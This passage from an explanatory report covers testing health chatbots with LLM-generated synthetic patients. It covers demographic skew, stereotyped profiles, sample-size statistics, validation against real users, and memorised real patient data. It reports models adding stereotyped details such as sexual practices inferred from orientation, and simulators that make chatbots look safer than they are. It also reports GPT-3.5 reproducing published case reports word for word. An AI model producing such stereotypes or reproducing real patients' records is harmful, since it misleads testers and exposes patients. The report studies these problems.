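The newer models did no better than GPT-4. For at least one racial group, the generated share was more than 20 points off in 14 of the 18 conditions with o3-mini, 16 with DeepSeek-R1 and 12 with GPT-4. The median SPD for Black patients was +44 points with o3-mini, +31 with DeepSeek-R1 and +15 with GPT-4. The GPT-4 figures come from the earlier study, whose prompts did not specify the country. The prompts for the newer models did, which should have helped them.

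Docking and colleagues also read the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 generated before 20 of its cases. The model described a disease as "more prevalent in" some group, without giving any figures, and then chose a patient from that group. This would explain much of the exaggeration. If 55% of people with a disease are women and the model always picks the more likely sex, all of its patients will be women.

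The direction of the skew can depend on the model and the task. *The Personality Trap* (2026) gave models the answers to a personality test and had them describe the person. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 produced mostly women, while two Llama models produced mostly men. Of the people GPT-4o produced, 29% were non-binary. Average age varied much less between models, from 28 to 32, and all the models placed most people in major US cities.

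None of these audits of age, sex and race covers a 2026 flagship model, so the size of the skew in current models is unknown. A developer can measure it in an afternoon by generating a few hundred profiles with the model and prompt they plan to use, then counting the patients in each age, sex and race group.

### Why the typical patient crowds out the others

Language models first learn to predict text, and then go through post-training, in which developers train them on chosen answers and on people's ratings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typicality bias in these ratings: people tend to prefer familiar text, so training on their preferences makes unusual answers rarer. The effect is roughly that of raising every probability $p_i$ to a power $\gamma$ greater than 1 and rescaling the results to add up to 1:

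$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{\gamma}}{\sum_j p_j^{\gamma}}$$

Suppose a profile has five independent traits and 60% of real patients have the typical value of each. Only 8% of real patients are typical in all five traits ($0.6^5$). With an illustrative $\gamma$ of 5, the share of generated patients with the typical value of each trait rises to 88%, and 54% are typical in all five. A modest shift in each trait can therefore make most of the generated patients alike.

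Sharpening alone can't explain why so many of the generated patients with high blood pressure are men. The same $\gamma$ would raise a real share of 52.2% men to only 61%, far below the 95.7% from Llama 2 13B. The model probably learned to associate high blood pressure with men from its training text, and post-training may then have strengthened that association.

Changing the sampling settings is unlikely to fix this. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed Olmo 3, an open model, through three kinds of post-training and found that the loss of variety was in the model's weights. When it happened depended on the training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites similar evidence from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. After post-training, models gave answers with the same meaning to 40% to 79% of the questions,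 however often researchers sampled them. Models also use some names especially often in fiction, such as Elara in stories by Google's Gemma.

Using several models may only partly cancel out such habits. According to *PRISM* (2026), different models also give similar answers to open-ended prompts. Judging by *The Personality Trap*, mixing models could bring the balance of men and women closer to reality but would do little to include more older people, whom all the models tended to leave out.

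### Right numbers, stereotyped patients

A set of profiles can include the right number of patients from every group and still stereotype them. *AI Patient Simulators Train Doctors on Biased Stereotypes* (Yesil, 2026) describes a September 2026 preprint on simulated patients for teaching medical students about PrEP, medicine that prevents HIV infection. The researchers combined six demographic traits in 216 ways and ran 4,320 conversations, an average of 20 per combination. Because the design fixed the number of patients in each group, counting them would not have revealed a problem.

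The language model added anal sex to the cases of 100% of gay men, 83% of bisexual men and 3% of heterosexual men. In a set with equal numbers of these men, a chatbot that guessed sexual practices from sexual orientation instead of asking would be right 93% of the time. It would score well on the test, even though the same guesswork would make it miss a heterosexual man who needs PrEP.

The preprint also examined the written cases and the live role-play separately. Women drank more alcohol in the written cases but less in the role-play, so the two biases cancelled out in the combined result. A developer who checks only the finished conversations would miss both, and might then use the written cases in a different simulator, where nothing would offset their bias. Yesil doesn't name the language model, and the preprint covers only one medical topic, so other models and illnesses may give different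 results.

Keough's simulated depression scores contain the opposite error as well. Black adults in the United States score 0.33 points higher than white adults on the PHQ-8 questionnaire. In the simulated data they scored 0.13 points lower, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. But the gap between people with low and high incomes grew from 2.0 points to 4.75. A developer testing whether a chatbot serves poor or Black patients worse would therefore start with patients whose depression scores differ too much by income and too little by race.

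Of the 28,800 simulated responses, 16 reached the range for severe depression, all from transgender personas. If a chatbot did badly on those 16, the tester couldn't tell whether the cause was the severity of the illness or the patient's gender.

Simulated patients can also lack the variety found within a real group. *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* found that simulated patients were least reliable for the groups whose real members differ most from one another. The simulations most closely matched well-educated people, men and people who seldom use health care.

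*StereoTales* (2026) looks for stereotypes without guessing them in advance. The method fixes one trait, such as a person's religion, and has a model write a story about that person. Another model then records what the story reveals about 19 traits, and can answer "unknown" for any of them. A developer could do the same with patients like Joan by fixing only the patient's sex and recording who fills the pill box. If a daughter fills it for nearly every woman and a wife fills it for nearly every man, the developer can compare those shares with a survey of real carers.

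### Representative sets and sets with coverage

A perfectly representative set may still be useless for testing a chatbot on a small group. To estimate a failure rate $p$ to within a margin $d$, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

independent patients. If the chatbot fails about 10% of the time and the tester wants to be within 5 points, then $n = 3.84 \times 0.09 / 0.0025$, or about 139.

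Suppose the tester wants that estimate for a group that makes up 2% of patients, which is about the share of the census population aged 85 or over. If the tester draws profiles at random in their real proportions, it takes 139 / 0.02 = 6,950 profiles to get an average of 139 from the group. About half of such samples will contain fewer than 139, and being 95% sure of getting enough takes nearly 8,000 profiles. With a quota, which fixes the number of profiles in each group, the tester needs only 139.

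Equal quotas make the overall score misleading unless the tester weights each group by its real share of patients. Ten groups of 139 patients need only 1,390 profiles, but a group that makes up 2% of real patients then counts for 10% of the unweighted score.

*VERA-MH* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide, uses quotas for the most important trait, the level of risk. Clinicians decided that 30 of its 100 personas should be at high risk, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. The quotas ensure that high-risk cases appear, but 30 personas are only enough to estimate a failure rate of about 10% to within 11 percentage points. Code assigned the other traits at random and independently, so if a quarter of the personas were over 65, only seven or eight of the high-risk personas would be over 65, and perhaps four of those would be women.

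A developer can also generate a wide range of profiles first, then sample from them to represent a real population. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI* describes this approach for the antidepressant aid that Shawon and colleagues tested. The first phase generated varied medical profiles, and the second selected from them at random, with probabilities based on how All of Us patients had responded to antidepressants. If testers keep the full set from the first phase, they can return to it for more profiles from a rare group that has few left after the selection.

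### How much 10,000 profiles are worth

All these sample sizes assume that the patients are independent, which generated patients often aren't. Suppose a developer writes 100 templates and has a model produce 100 variants of each by changing the name, the job and the wording. If a chatbot fails on one variant, it will probably fail on others from the same template. The effective sample size is the number of independent patients that would give an equally precise estimate:

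$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of profiles, $m$ is the number of variants per template, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the chatbot's results on two variants of the same template. With a correlation of 0.2, the 10,000 profiles provide about as much information as 480 independent cases (10,000 / 20.8).

| Templates | Variants of each | Profiles | Effective sample size |
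|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 357 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 481 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 498 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 3,571 |

Adding templates helps a great deal, but adding variants soon stops helping, because 100 templates with this correlation are equivalent to at most 500 independent cases (100 / 0.2). For a failure rate of 10%, the margin of error with 480 independent cases is 2.7 points, but a tester who counts all 10,000 cases as independent will report 0.6 points.

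Reusing templates reduces precision most for small groups. If the template sets the patient's age and 2% of the templates describe someone over 85, all 200 profiles of people over 85 come from two templates. Those 200 profiles give less information than ten independent cases would, and the margin of error for the group is 19 points. The 139 profiles in a quota also have to come from many different templates.

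In Keough's study, each model answered 30 times for each combination of traits and prompt style. Treating the 28,800 answers as independent would have made the standard errors four to seven times too small. Because the required sample size grows with the square of the precision, the answers were equivalent to between about 600 and 1,800 independent ones. Keough therefore did the statistics on the averages for each combination.

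Sharoff and colleagues made 12,960 texts by combining all 28 values of eight traits: two ages, two sexes, three options for sexuality, three for ethnicity, six diagnoses, three options for medication, five for risks and four for treatment. This suits their purpose of finding out how each trait changes the writing, but the "older" patients are 50, and generating more texts from the same values would not add anyone older.

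Developers have to estimate the correlation $\rho$ from the chatbot's results rather than from the profiles, by running several variants of each template and comparing how much the scores vary within templates and between them. The same set of profiles can have a low $\rho$ for a question about tone and a high one for a question about drug doses. The similarity between profiles is an advantage only when the profiles are paired.

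### Quotas, sampled traits, weights and duplicate filters

Quotas guarantee coverage only for the groups a developer thinks of, and the number of quotas grows quickly when attributes are combined. *Dr. Bias* (2025) crossed four age groups, three options for sex and seven ethnic groups to make 84 profiles. Putting 139 independent patients in each of those combinations would require 11,676 patients. A quota also sets only a patient's group labels, and the model may still fill in the rest of the profile with stereotypes. *VERA-MH* warns that this risk is greatest for people who belong to several groups at once.

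Drawing traits from official statistics, as in the Canadian psychiatric profiles, makes those traits representative. However, groups that are rare in the population are also rare among the profiles, and traits the statistics don't cover still follow the model's usual patterns. If the statistics come from patient data with noise added to protect privacy, the rarest groups may already be missing from them.

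Weighting the groups by their real shares costs precision. The effective sample size of a weighted set is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of patient $i$. GPT-4o mini produced 18 women and 232 men in the St Andrews study. To make women count for 51%, each woman needs about 13 times the weight of a man, and the 250 patients are then worth about 65. Half the score would depend on 18 women, at least nine of whom are called Emily. Correcting the content by group doesn't work well either. When Keough predicted depression scores by adding up a separate adjustment for each trait, the predictions for some combinations of income and gender were still wrong by about 0.4 points in either direction.

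Duplicate filters remove profiles that are too similar. A common measure is the Jaccard similarity, the number of different words that two texts share divided by the number of different words in both together:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Docking and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.35 between cases in the same group, and fewer than 0.1% of pairs scored above 0.8. Two cases can be worded completely differently and still both describe a 47-year-old man called John, so a filter based on text similarity can miss repeated demographics. A filter set at 0.8 would have removed almost nothing from this set, even though Black patients were over-represented by 31 to 44 points.

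It is more useful to measure the variety of the traits themselves, for example with the effective number of categories, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the share of patients in category $i$. This number is 10 if patients are split equally among ten categories and 1 if they are all in one. For the 18 age groups in the St Andrews study, the effective number is about 17 in the census, 2.4 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.8 for GPT-4o mini. A high number doesn't make a set representative, since real patients aren't spread evenly over all ages, but a number near 1 shows that something is wrong.

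Developers can also use verbalized sampling, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends. The model lists several answers with a probability for each, and code picks one using those probabilities. If asked for ten possible carers for Joan, for example, the model may include a neighbour or a grandson, whom it would hardly ever choose if asked for only one. The stated probabilities may still be wrong, just as Keough's depression scores were too high even though the prompt asked for realistic ones. It is safer to use the model's list of options but take the probabilities from a survey.

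### When only the name changes

Many tests of bias add a label to an otherwise fixed case. *Dr. Bias* had Llama 3 8B write 500 medical questions for each of the 84 profiles without telling it which profile they were for, then put a short description of the patient in front of each question. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* describes a way to change a patient's gender throughout the notes so that a grading model can compare the summaries written about men and women.

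A demographic label can contradict the case it is added to. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested a medical exam question about a 25-year-old woman with painful double vision, adding a different combination of sex and ethnicity before the question each time. The model's answer changed for two of the six combinations, a Black man and a Hispanic man. The clinical facts were unchanged, and the paper treats the changed answers as a failure. But both labels described a man while the question described a woman, so the contradiction may have contributed. Developers should check that every label fits the text before counting changed answers.

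A label also leaves out the circumstances that make groups differ. Suppose a developer changes only the name in Joan Hale's profile, to Amina Hussain. The new profile can show whether a chatbot responds differently to the name, but Amina still skipped breakfast for the same reason as Joan. If she were fasting for Ramadan, she would eat nothing until sunset, and a second glipizide tablet would be more dangerous. Testing with renamed patients would not reveal whether the chatbot asks about fasting.

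Asking the model to make Amina's profile more culturally realistic could bring back the stereotype that every Muslim patient fasts. The developer can instead make fasting a separate trait that code assigns at random, so that some Muslim patients fast and others don't. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* applies a similar rule to personality, which its designers wanted to set independently of diagnosis so that people with the same illness don't all talk alike. It also calls for local experts to adapt the profiles to their culture. They can tell the developer which circumstances belong in the table, including some that neither the developer nor the model would have thought of.

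## Whether results with simulated patients hold for real people

Suppose a chatbot gives safe advice in 90 of 100 conversations with a simulated Joan Hale. Its developer would like to conclude that it would do about as well with 100 real people in her position. Testing this requires giving real people and simulated patients the same problem and chatbot, then comparing the results. A team at the University of Oxford did this with three language models.

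### The Oxford trial

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors had written ten medical scenarios, ranging from hay fever to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right course of action for each from five options, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the agreed answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

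Participants imagined the scenario happening to them at home. They chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The team counted the conditions as correct if any of them was on the doctors' list. Three randomly assigned groups each used a different 2024 model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a health website they trusted. Each group gave 600 answers.

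| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People given a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as the control group. They were less likely to name a relevant condition, and the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high.

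In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 94.9% when they were given the whole scenario, so people had often left out something important. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the team read closely, the first message left out necessary information. One person with gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in nearly the same words, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

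People then failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than choosing at random from the models' suggestions.

### The same test with simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with a patient simulator running on GPT-4o. They told it that it had no medical knowledge, should use everyday language and reasonably short messages, and must not invent symptoms. It had ten conversations with each of the three models about each scenario, 300 in total, and answered the same two questions at the end.

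The simulated patients did better than the real people on both questions. They also differed from one another far less than real people given the same scenario and model did. For the course of action, all ten simulated patients were right or all ten were wrong in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

Repeating a conversation with this simulator was therefore more like asking one person ten times than asking ten people. The team calculated a margin of error of 5.6 points for the 57.3% figure by treating the 300 conversations as independent. For estimating results on other illnesses, they provide closer to the amount of information in 30 independent conversations, which gives a margin of about 18 points.

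### What a slope near zero means

A simulator that is too optimistic could still be useful if it found the same scenarios hard as real people do. The team tested this with a linear regression, which fits a straight line to the scores for the ten scenarios:

$$h_s = a + b\,m_s$$

Here $h_s$ is real people's accuracy on scenario $s$, $m_s$ is simulated patients' accuracy on the same scenario, and $b$ is the slope. If the slope is 1, real people score 10 points higher, on average, on a scenario where simulated patients score 10 points higher. If the slope is 0, the simulated score doesn't help predict the real one.

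| Model | Slope for course of action | Slope for conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The slopes for the course of action are harder to interpret than they look, because a slope depends on how spread out the scores are as well as on how well they agree:

$$b = r\,\frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_m}$$

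In this formula, $r$ is the correlation, and $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_m$ are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores. The simulated scores are nearly all 0% or 100%, so their standard deviation is close to 50 points. If the real scores had a standard deviation of 20 points (a made-up figure), even a perfect correlation would give a slope of only 0.4. The simulator may therefore have partly captured which scenarios lead people to the wrong course of action. For conditions, a slope near zero means a correlation near zero, regardless of the standard deviations. With only ten scenarios, the margins of error are wide, but all three exclude a slope of 1.

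The slope of real people's scores against simulated patients' scores matters to anyone who uses simulation to choose between chatbots. Suppose simulated patients name a relevant condition 80% of the time with one chatbot and 60% with another. If the slope is 1, the developer can expect a gap of 20 points with real people. If it is 0, the best prediction is the same score for both, and choosing the chatbot that did better in simulation is no better than choosing at random.

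Applying the slopes in this way goes beyond the analysis by Bean and colleagues, who compared scenarios within each model. With only three models, they could not properly test whether a simulator ranks chatbots in the right order. Their results with real people show how a ranking can change with the choice of measure. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition in 73% of its conversations, more than the other two models, but its users listed the fewest relevant conditions. The differences are small enough that chance could explain them. Still, most tests with simulated patients score only what the chatbot wrote, so they would miss any information lost between the chatbot's advice and the person's decision.

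### What the trial leaves open

The trial tested only one simulator, with one short prompt that gave the simulated patient no personality and no rule for holding facts back. Other developers have since added both. A simulator with such controls, like the one Schlager and colleagues built, might have done better in the trial.

The models are also old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether users would benefit. A 2026 chatbot that asks more questions could recover some of the facts people leave out, but if its answers are longer and more complicated, people may find it even harder to pick out the main point.

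The participants were also acting. They earned £2.25 each and had no pain or fear, and The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* notes that sick people might communicate differently. Someone with gallstones can feel where it hurts, while a participant has to remember it from a page of text. But a frightened person may leave out more. This limits what we can learn about patients from the trial, but it can't explain why real and simulated users got different results, since both worked from the same text.

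### A simulator built from 2,053 real conversations

The strongest reply to the Oxford result comes from Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026), in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*. In 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot, they found that people varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. They then built a simulator with separate parts for the clinical content, the patient's emotional state, the patient's conversational strategy, and the style of the messages. A developer can therefore simulate the same illness in a calm patient or a frightened one.

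Fifteen people tried to tell the simulated conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time. If half the conversations were real, graders would score 50% by guessing, and 55% by recognising one conversation in ten and guessing the rest (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5). Very little therefore distinguished the simulated conversations from the real ones.

The team then used five patient personas to test how well four language models judged urgency, in 1,164 cases graded by clinicians. How a patient communicated could significantly change the triage result. A chatbot tested only on calm, articulate patients could therefore look safer than it is. Matos and colleagues list Verily Health as the affiliation of nine of the eleven authors. The company has its own health assistant and therefore a commercial interest in the subject, although the finding is unfavorable to health chatbots.

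This simulator avoids the Oxford simulator's most obvious weaknesses. But when graders can't tell its conversations from real ones, that shows only that the conversations look real. To check the triage results, the developer would have to compare them with those of real patients who have the same problems and communicate in the same ways.

### Passing for real and predicting results

A test can give the wrong result even when every simulated conversation is believable. Suppose 60% of real people in Joan's position would not mention that they had skipped breakfast, but only 10% of simulated patients leave it out. A grader would accept any of these conversations because the error, as with Keough's simulated patients, is in how often each kind occurs.

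The effect on a chatbot's score depends on whether it asks about food. In the made-up figures below, chatbot A gives excellent advice based on the facts it has but never asks about food, while chatbot B always asks.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe advice if the patient mentions breakfast | 98% | 85% |
| Safe advice if she doesn't | 20% | 85% |
| Score with simulated patients (10% don't mention it) | 90% | 85% |
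| Score with real people (60% don't mention it) | 51% | 85% |

The simulation picks the wrong chatbot, and no grader reading single conversations could have noticed why.

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) name the two things a developer can check. Content validity means that simulated conversations reflect real ones. Concurrent validity means that a test with simulated users gives similar results to one with real users. They complain that researchers who test chatbots with simulated users often check only concurrent validity.

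Developers of patient simulators often check the patients but not the results. *VeriSim* (2026), which makes simulated patients harder to understand, had people rate their realism and got an average of 4.05 out of 5. For *DischargeBench*, two emergency doctors talked to 48 simulated patients and rated, for example, whether each one's language fitted the assigned level of education. *TeleMedBench* (2026) checks whether the patient's replies agree with the case record and whether the patient gets through a list of planned questions and disclosures. A simulator needs to pass such checks, but chatbot A would still win with a simulator that passed all of them.

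Experts can also disagree about how realistic a simulated patient is. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared replies from two simulators in 41 conversations. They preferred the new simulator in 46% of cases and the old one in 24%, and rated the rest as comparable. Their agreement was only 0.06 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.48 when the researchers counted only definite judgements within each physician's area of confidence.

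### How simulated users differ from people

The largest direct comparison comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop in 165 tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an order. An AI agent running on GPT-5.2 handled their requests. The team then had 31 simulators do the same tasks with the same agent.

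The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models made the agent look better than it was with people. These models tended to give all the details at once, while a person might mention only the return and wait for questions. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and only 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages. Simulated customers also complained less about the agent's mistakes. More capable models were not reliably closer to people.

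Zhou and colleagues also measured how well each simulator predicted the agent's success. They sorted the tasks into groups by difficulty and averaged the gaps between simulated and real success:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b)-\hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of tasks in difficulty group $b$, $N$ is the total number of tasks, and the two $\hat p$ values are the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers. A result of 0 means the rates match in every group.

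The results support judging how real a simulator seems separately from how well it predicts results. In the main comparison of 16 simulators, GPT-4o had the smallest error, at 0.096, which is only slightly more than the difference between groups of people (0.081). But it scored only 31.5 out of 100 for talking like a person. Qwen3-235B had the highest score, 60.8, and a slightly larger error, 0.117. The two errors are too close to show which model predicts better, but sounding more human didn't give Qwen an advantage.

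Zhou and colleagues studied customer service and warn that their results may not extend to clinical conversations. Liu and colleagues used data closer to medicine: 1,000 real conversations with chatbots, covering 16 subjects that include general health, mental health and nutrition. They summarised the user's task in each conversation and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks with a chatbot running on GPT-4o mini.

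Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-4o mini wrote 418 when simulating a user and GPT-5.2 wrote 659. The simulated users also revealed more about their lives, expressed joy more often and were more easily satisfied. With a persona that suited the task, such as an adult with newly diagnosed diabetes, GPT-4o mini's average rose to 524 words and GPT-5.2's to 2,102. Detailed patient profiles carry the same risk, because the extra detail probably gives the simulator more to recite.

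However, reply length alone is a poor guide to realism. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* compared simulated respiratory patients with human actors in a different kind of conversation, the medical interview. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the actors in reply length, but the simulated patients still produced too few hesitations and fillers such as "um". Claude Sonnet 4.6 was closer to the actors in how often it repeated words. Developers could therefore pick different simulators depending on which measure they used.

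### Patients who don't understand

Medical conversations can be especially dangerous when a patient has misunderstood something or can't find an instruction. To study whether personas reproduce this confusion, Ma, Zhu and colleagues gave people and language models the same written instructions for patients leaving hospital. A news report in October 2026 described their paper, *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*.

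Ninety-nine people each read three of four summaries and answered ten questions about each, such as whether they knew their diagnosis and how clear they found the text. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered as people of different ages, sexes, ethnicities and levels of education. All four models chose "I don't know" and "Not provided" less often than people did. On three of the summaries, Sonnet 4.5 nearly always answered that it had found facts such as the diagnosis, while between 54% and 87% of people answered that the text didn't provide them or that they didn't know.

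The model may understand written text better than the patient it simulates. If a chatbot explains a medicine badly, a simulated patient can work out what it meant and carry on, and the transcript then does not show that a real patient would have been confused.

Sonnet 4.5 made the opposite mistake about how clear people found the summaries. When it played people with less education, it rated the summaries as less clear than such people did. On three of the four summaries, the real people's most common answer was "very clear". The simulated patient therefore reports confusion despite finding the facts, whereas a real patient may feel confident after missing them. A chatbot that checks understanding by asking "Is that clear?" would get a useful warning from the simulated patient but false reassurance from the real one.

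The choice of model made a large difference. On the questions with "I don't know" or "Not provided" as an option, Opus 4.6 matched people's most common answer 83% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 only 24%. The format may also have contributed to the mismatches, because the models had to answer with a single letter and so couldn't express doubt in words. Letting them reason first brought Sonnet 4.5 much closer to people on the factual questions about one summary, but hardly changed GPT-5.2's answers. On questions about how clear and easy another summary was, 23% of people's answers were among the less favourable options, which neither model chose even after reasoning.

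The participants were volunteers from an online panel rather than patients who had just left hospital, and only one was 65 or over. The study is therefore weak evidence about how well a model would play someone like Joan.

### Better prompts and fine-tuning

Telling the simulator to write less, be less polite and hold things back may not make it more like a real person overall. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona prompt based on their own findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall likeness to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the error in predicted success rose from 0.18 to 0.29. They call this a small first experiment, so it doesn't rule out a better prompt.

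Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AUTOSIM*, studied simulated users of a conversational search engine. They trained a classifier to distinguish simulated messages from real ones and measured its performance by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With an ordinary prompt, the simulator wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users, and the classifier reached an AUC of 0.88. A prompt asking for short, plain messages corrected the length, but the messages were still easy to recognise. When the prompt included examples of real messages, the AUC was 0.94, and no prompting method brought it much below 0.85.

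Fine-tuning a small open model on real users' messages lowered the AUC to 0.45. Three people who read whole conversations picked out the ordinary simulator in at least 28 of 30 trials, but the fine-tuned one in at most 11 of 30. The simulator also had to search the way people do. On one set of questions, searches by real users and by the fine-tuned simulator both found something relevant 14% of the time, compared with 57% for the ordinary simulator.

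The ordinary simulator was therefore most misleading where real people failed. The team detected no such bias on an easier set of questions. A developer who checked a simulator only on easy cases could conclude it was accurate and then trust it on hard ones.

Some results held up despite the unrealistic messages. A language model that judged search results from the user's point of view ranked twelve search systems in much the same order as human assessors, and removing the user's persona made no real difference. A simulation can therefore rank systems correctly while exaggerating how well all of them work. But this ranking depended on judging whether a passage was relevant, which a strong model does well. The ranking of two health chatbots may depend instead on which one asks about a detail such as breakfast, in which case the simulated patient's behaviour matters much more.

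Fine-tuning a simulator does not guarantee that results will hold for real people either. Zhou and colleagues tested four models that others had trained to behave like people, and the agent did worse with all four than with real customers. They attribute this to the models' trouble following the instructions for each task. One model sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues had the advantage of training on messages from the same kind of search conversation that they tested. An equivalent patient simulator would need to be trained on many conversations with real patients.

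### What a validation study would need

A convincing study would test the same chatbots on the same scenarios with real and simulated users, and record what each user decides at the end. To check whether simulated users produce the same ranking of chatbots as real users, it would need more than three chatbots. Three chatbots can be ranked in only six ways, so a simulator that ranked them at random would have a one-in-six chance of matching the real order. With five chatbots, the chance would be one in 120.

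The study would also have to compare which scenarios the chatbot fails, because two tests can have the same average but different failures. Suppose a chatbot handles 80 of 100 scenarios safely both with real people and with simulated patients. The 20 scenarios it fails could still differ between the two tests.

| Scenarios | Unsafe with real people | Safe with real people |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 4 | 16 |
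| Safe in simulation | 16 | 64 |

The averages agree perfectly, but the simulation found only four of the 20 scenarios that are unsafe with real people, the number expected by chance (20% of 20). A developer who fixed every scenario that failed in simulation would leave the other 16 unsafe. Researchers should therefore report the share of real failures that the simulation found, preferably listing the most dangerous ones separately.

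Finding rare failures takes many people per scenario. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to one person in 20, the chance of seeing this at least once is 40% in ten conversations and 95% in 60. Bean and colleagues had 60 answers for each scenario and model, which ten runs of a simulator that nearly always behaves the same way cannot replace.

The study also needs to measure how closely people match each other, because no simulator can match them more closely than that. Ma and colleagues split their participants at random into halves and measured how much the halves differed. If one half predicts the other's results poorly, a simulator's poor predictions may be due to too few participants, but if the halves agree well, the simulator is the cause.

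Zhou and colleagues add that researchers should use one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and a different set to test it. They say people could repeat just some of the simulated tasks, as long as those tasks cover each subject and include both easy and hard ones, and the researchers report whether the ranking and the main conclusions hold. The result would apply only to the simulator and chatbots tested. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing only the model that played the user changed an agent's measured success rate by about nine percentage points, so a developer who replaces the simulator needs to repeat the check.

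Such checks may cost less than developers assume. The 1,298 people in the Oxford trial received £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, although the doctors' time and the software cost extra. Researchers can also test emergencies without endangering anyone, because the paid volunteers are acting out a scenario. Bean and colleagues recommend starting this way and moving to more realistic conditions once chatbots succeed. The last step is to test with people who are really ill. Their conversations contain private details, which developers hoped to avoid by using invented patients.

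## How real patients' data can end up in synthetic profiles

Real patients' details can also reach a chatbot test without any real patient taking part. This can happen by five routes:

1. The model's maker trains it on text about real patients.
2. The developer puts real records in the prompt as examples.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on real records.
4. The developer has the model rewrite one person's story as a profile.
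5. The developer sends real data to the company that runs the model, which is a disclosure even if the finished profiles contain nothing real.

### Published cases in the training text

A language model's training text often includes medical articles about individual patients. Training raises the probability the model assigns to each next word in these articles. For some passages, the probabilities become so high that the model can reproduce the whole passage, which is called memorisation.

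While preparing the study *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 could return the exact text of a published case report when given only the patient's information and condition. The patients came from PMC-Patients, a collection of 167,000 patient summaries from published case reports. The researchers suspected that the older reports were in GPT-3.5's training data, so they used only the newest 4%.

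They report this finding in one sentence of their methods, without giving the number of reports they tried or the number the model reproduced word for word. It shows that a model of that generation could reproduce a real case, but not how often. The patients had also agreed to publication, so the reproduced text was already public.

Tests on newer models have found much less memorisation. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), models given the title and first sentence of a published case report did not reproduce the second. *EarlyDx* (2026), a test of early diagnosis that includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had company-owned models continue radiology reports from the MIMIC hospital records. The longest match was 12 tokens (words or pieces of words). A stock phrase such as "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax" is nearly that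 long, so a match of this length is weak evidence of memorisation, though the models may still have seen the reports.

All these tests gave the model part of a real case, which a developer asking for an invented patient doesn't do. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) used ordinary requests, which are closer to what a developer would send, and searched the web for the wording of the answers. In the most extreme cases, nearly 100% of an answer matched existing web pages, often with snippets from several sources. A profile assembled this way would not describe any single person, but one of the snippets could still be about a real patient.

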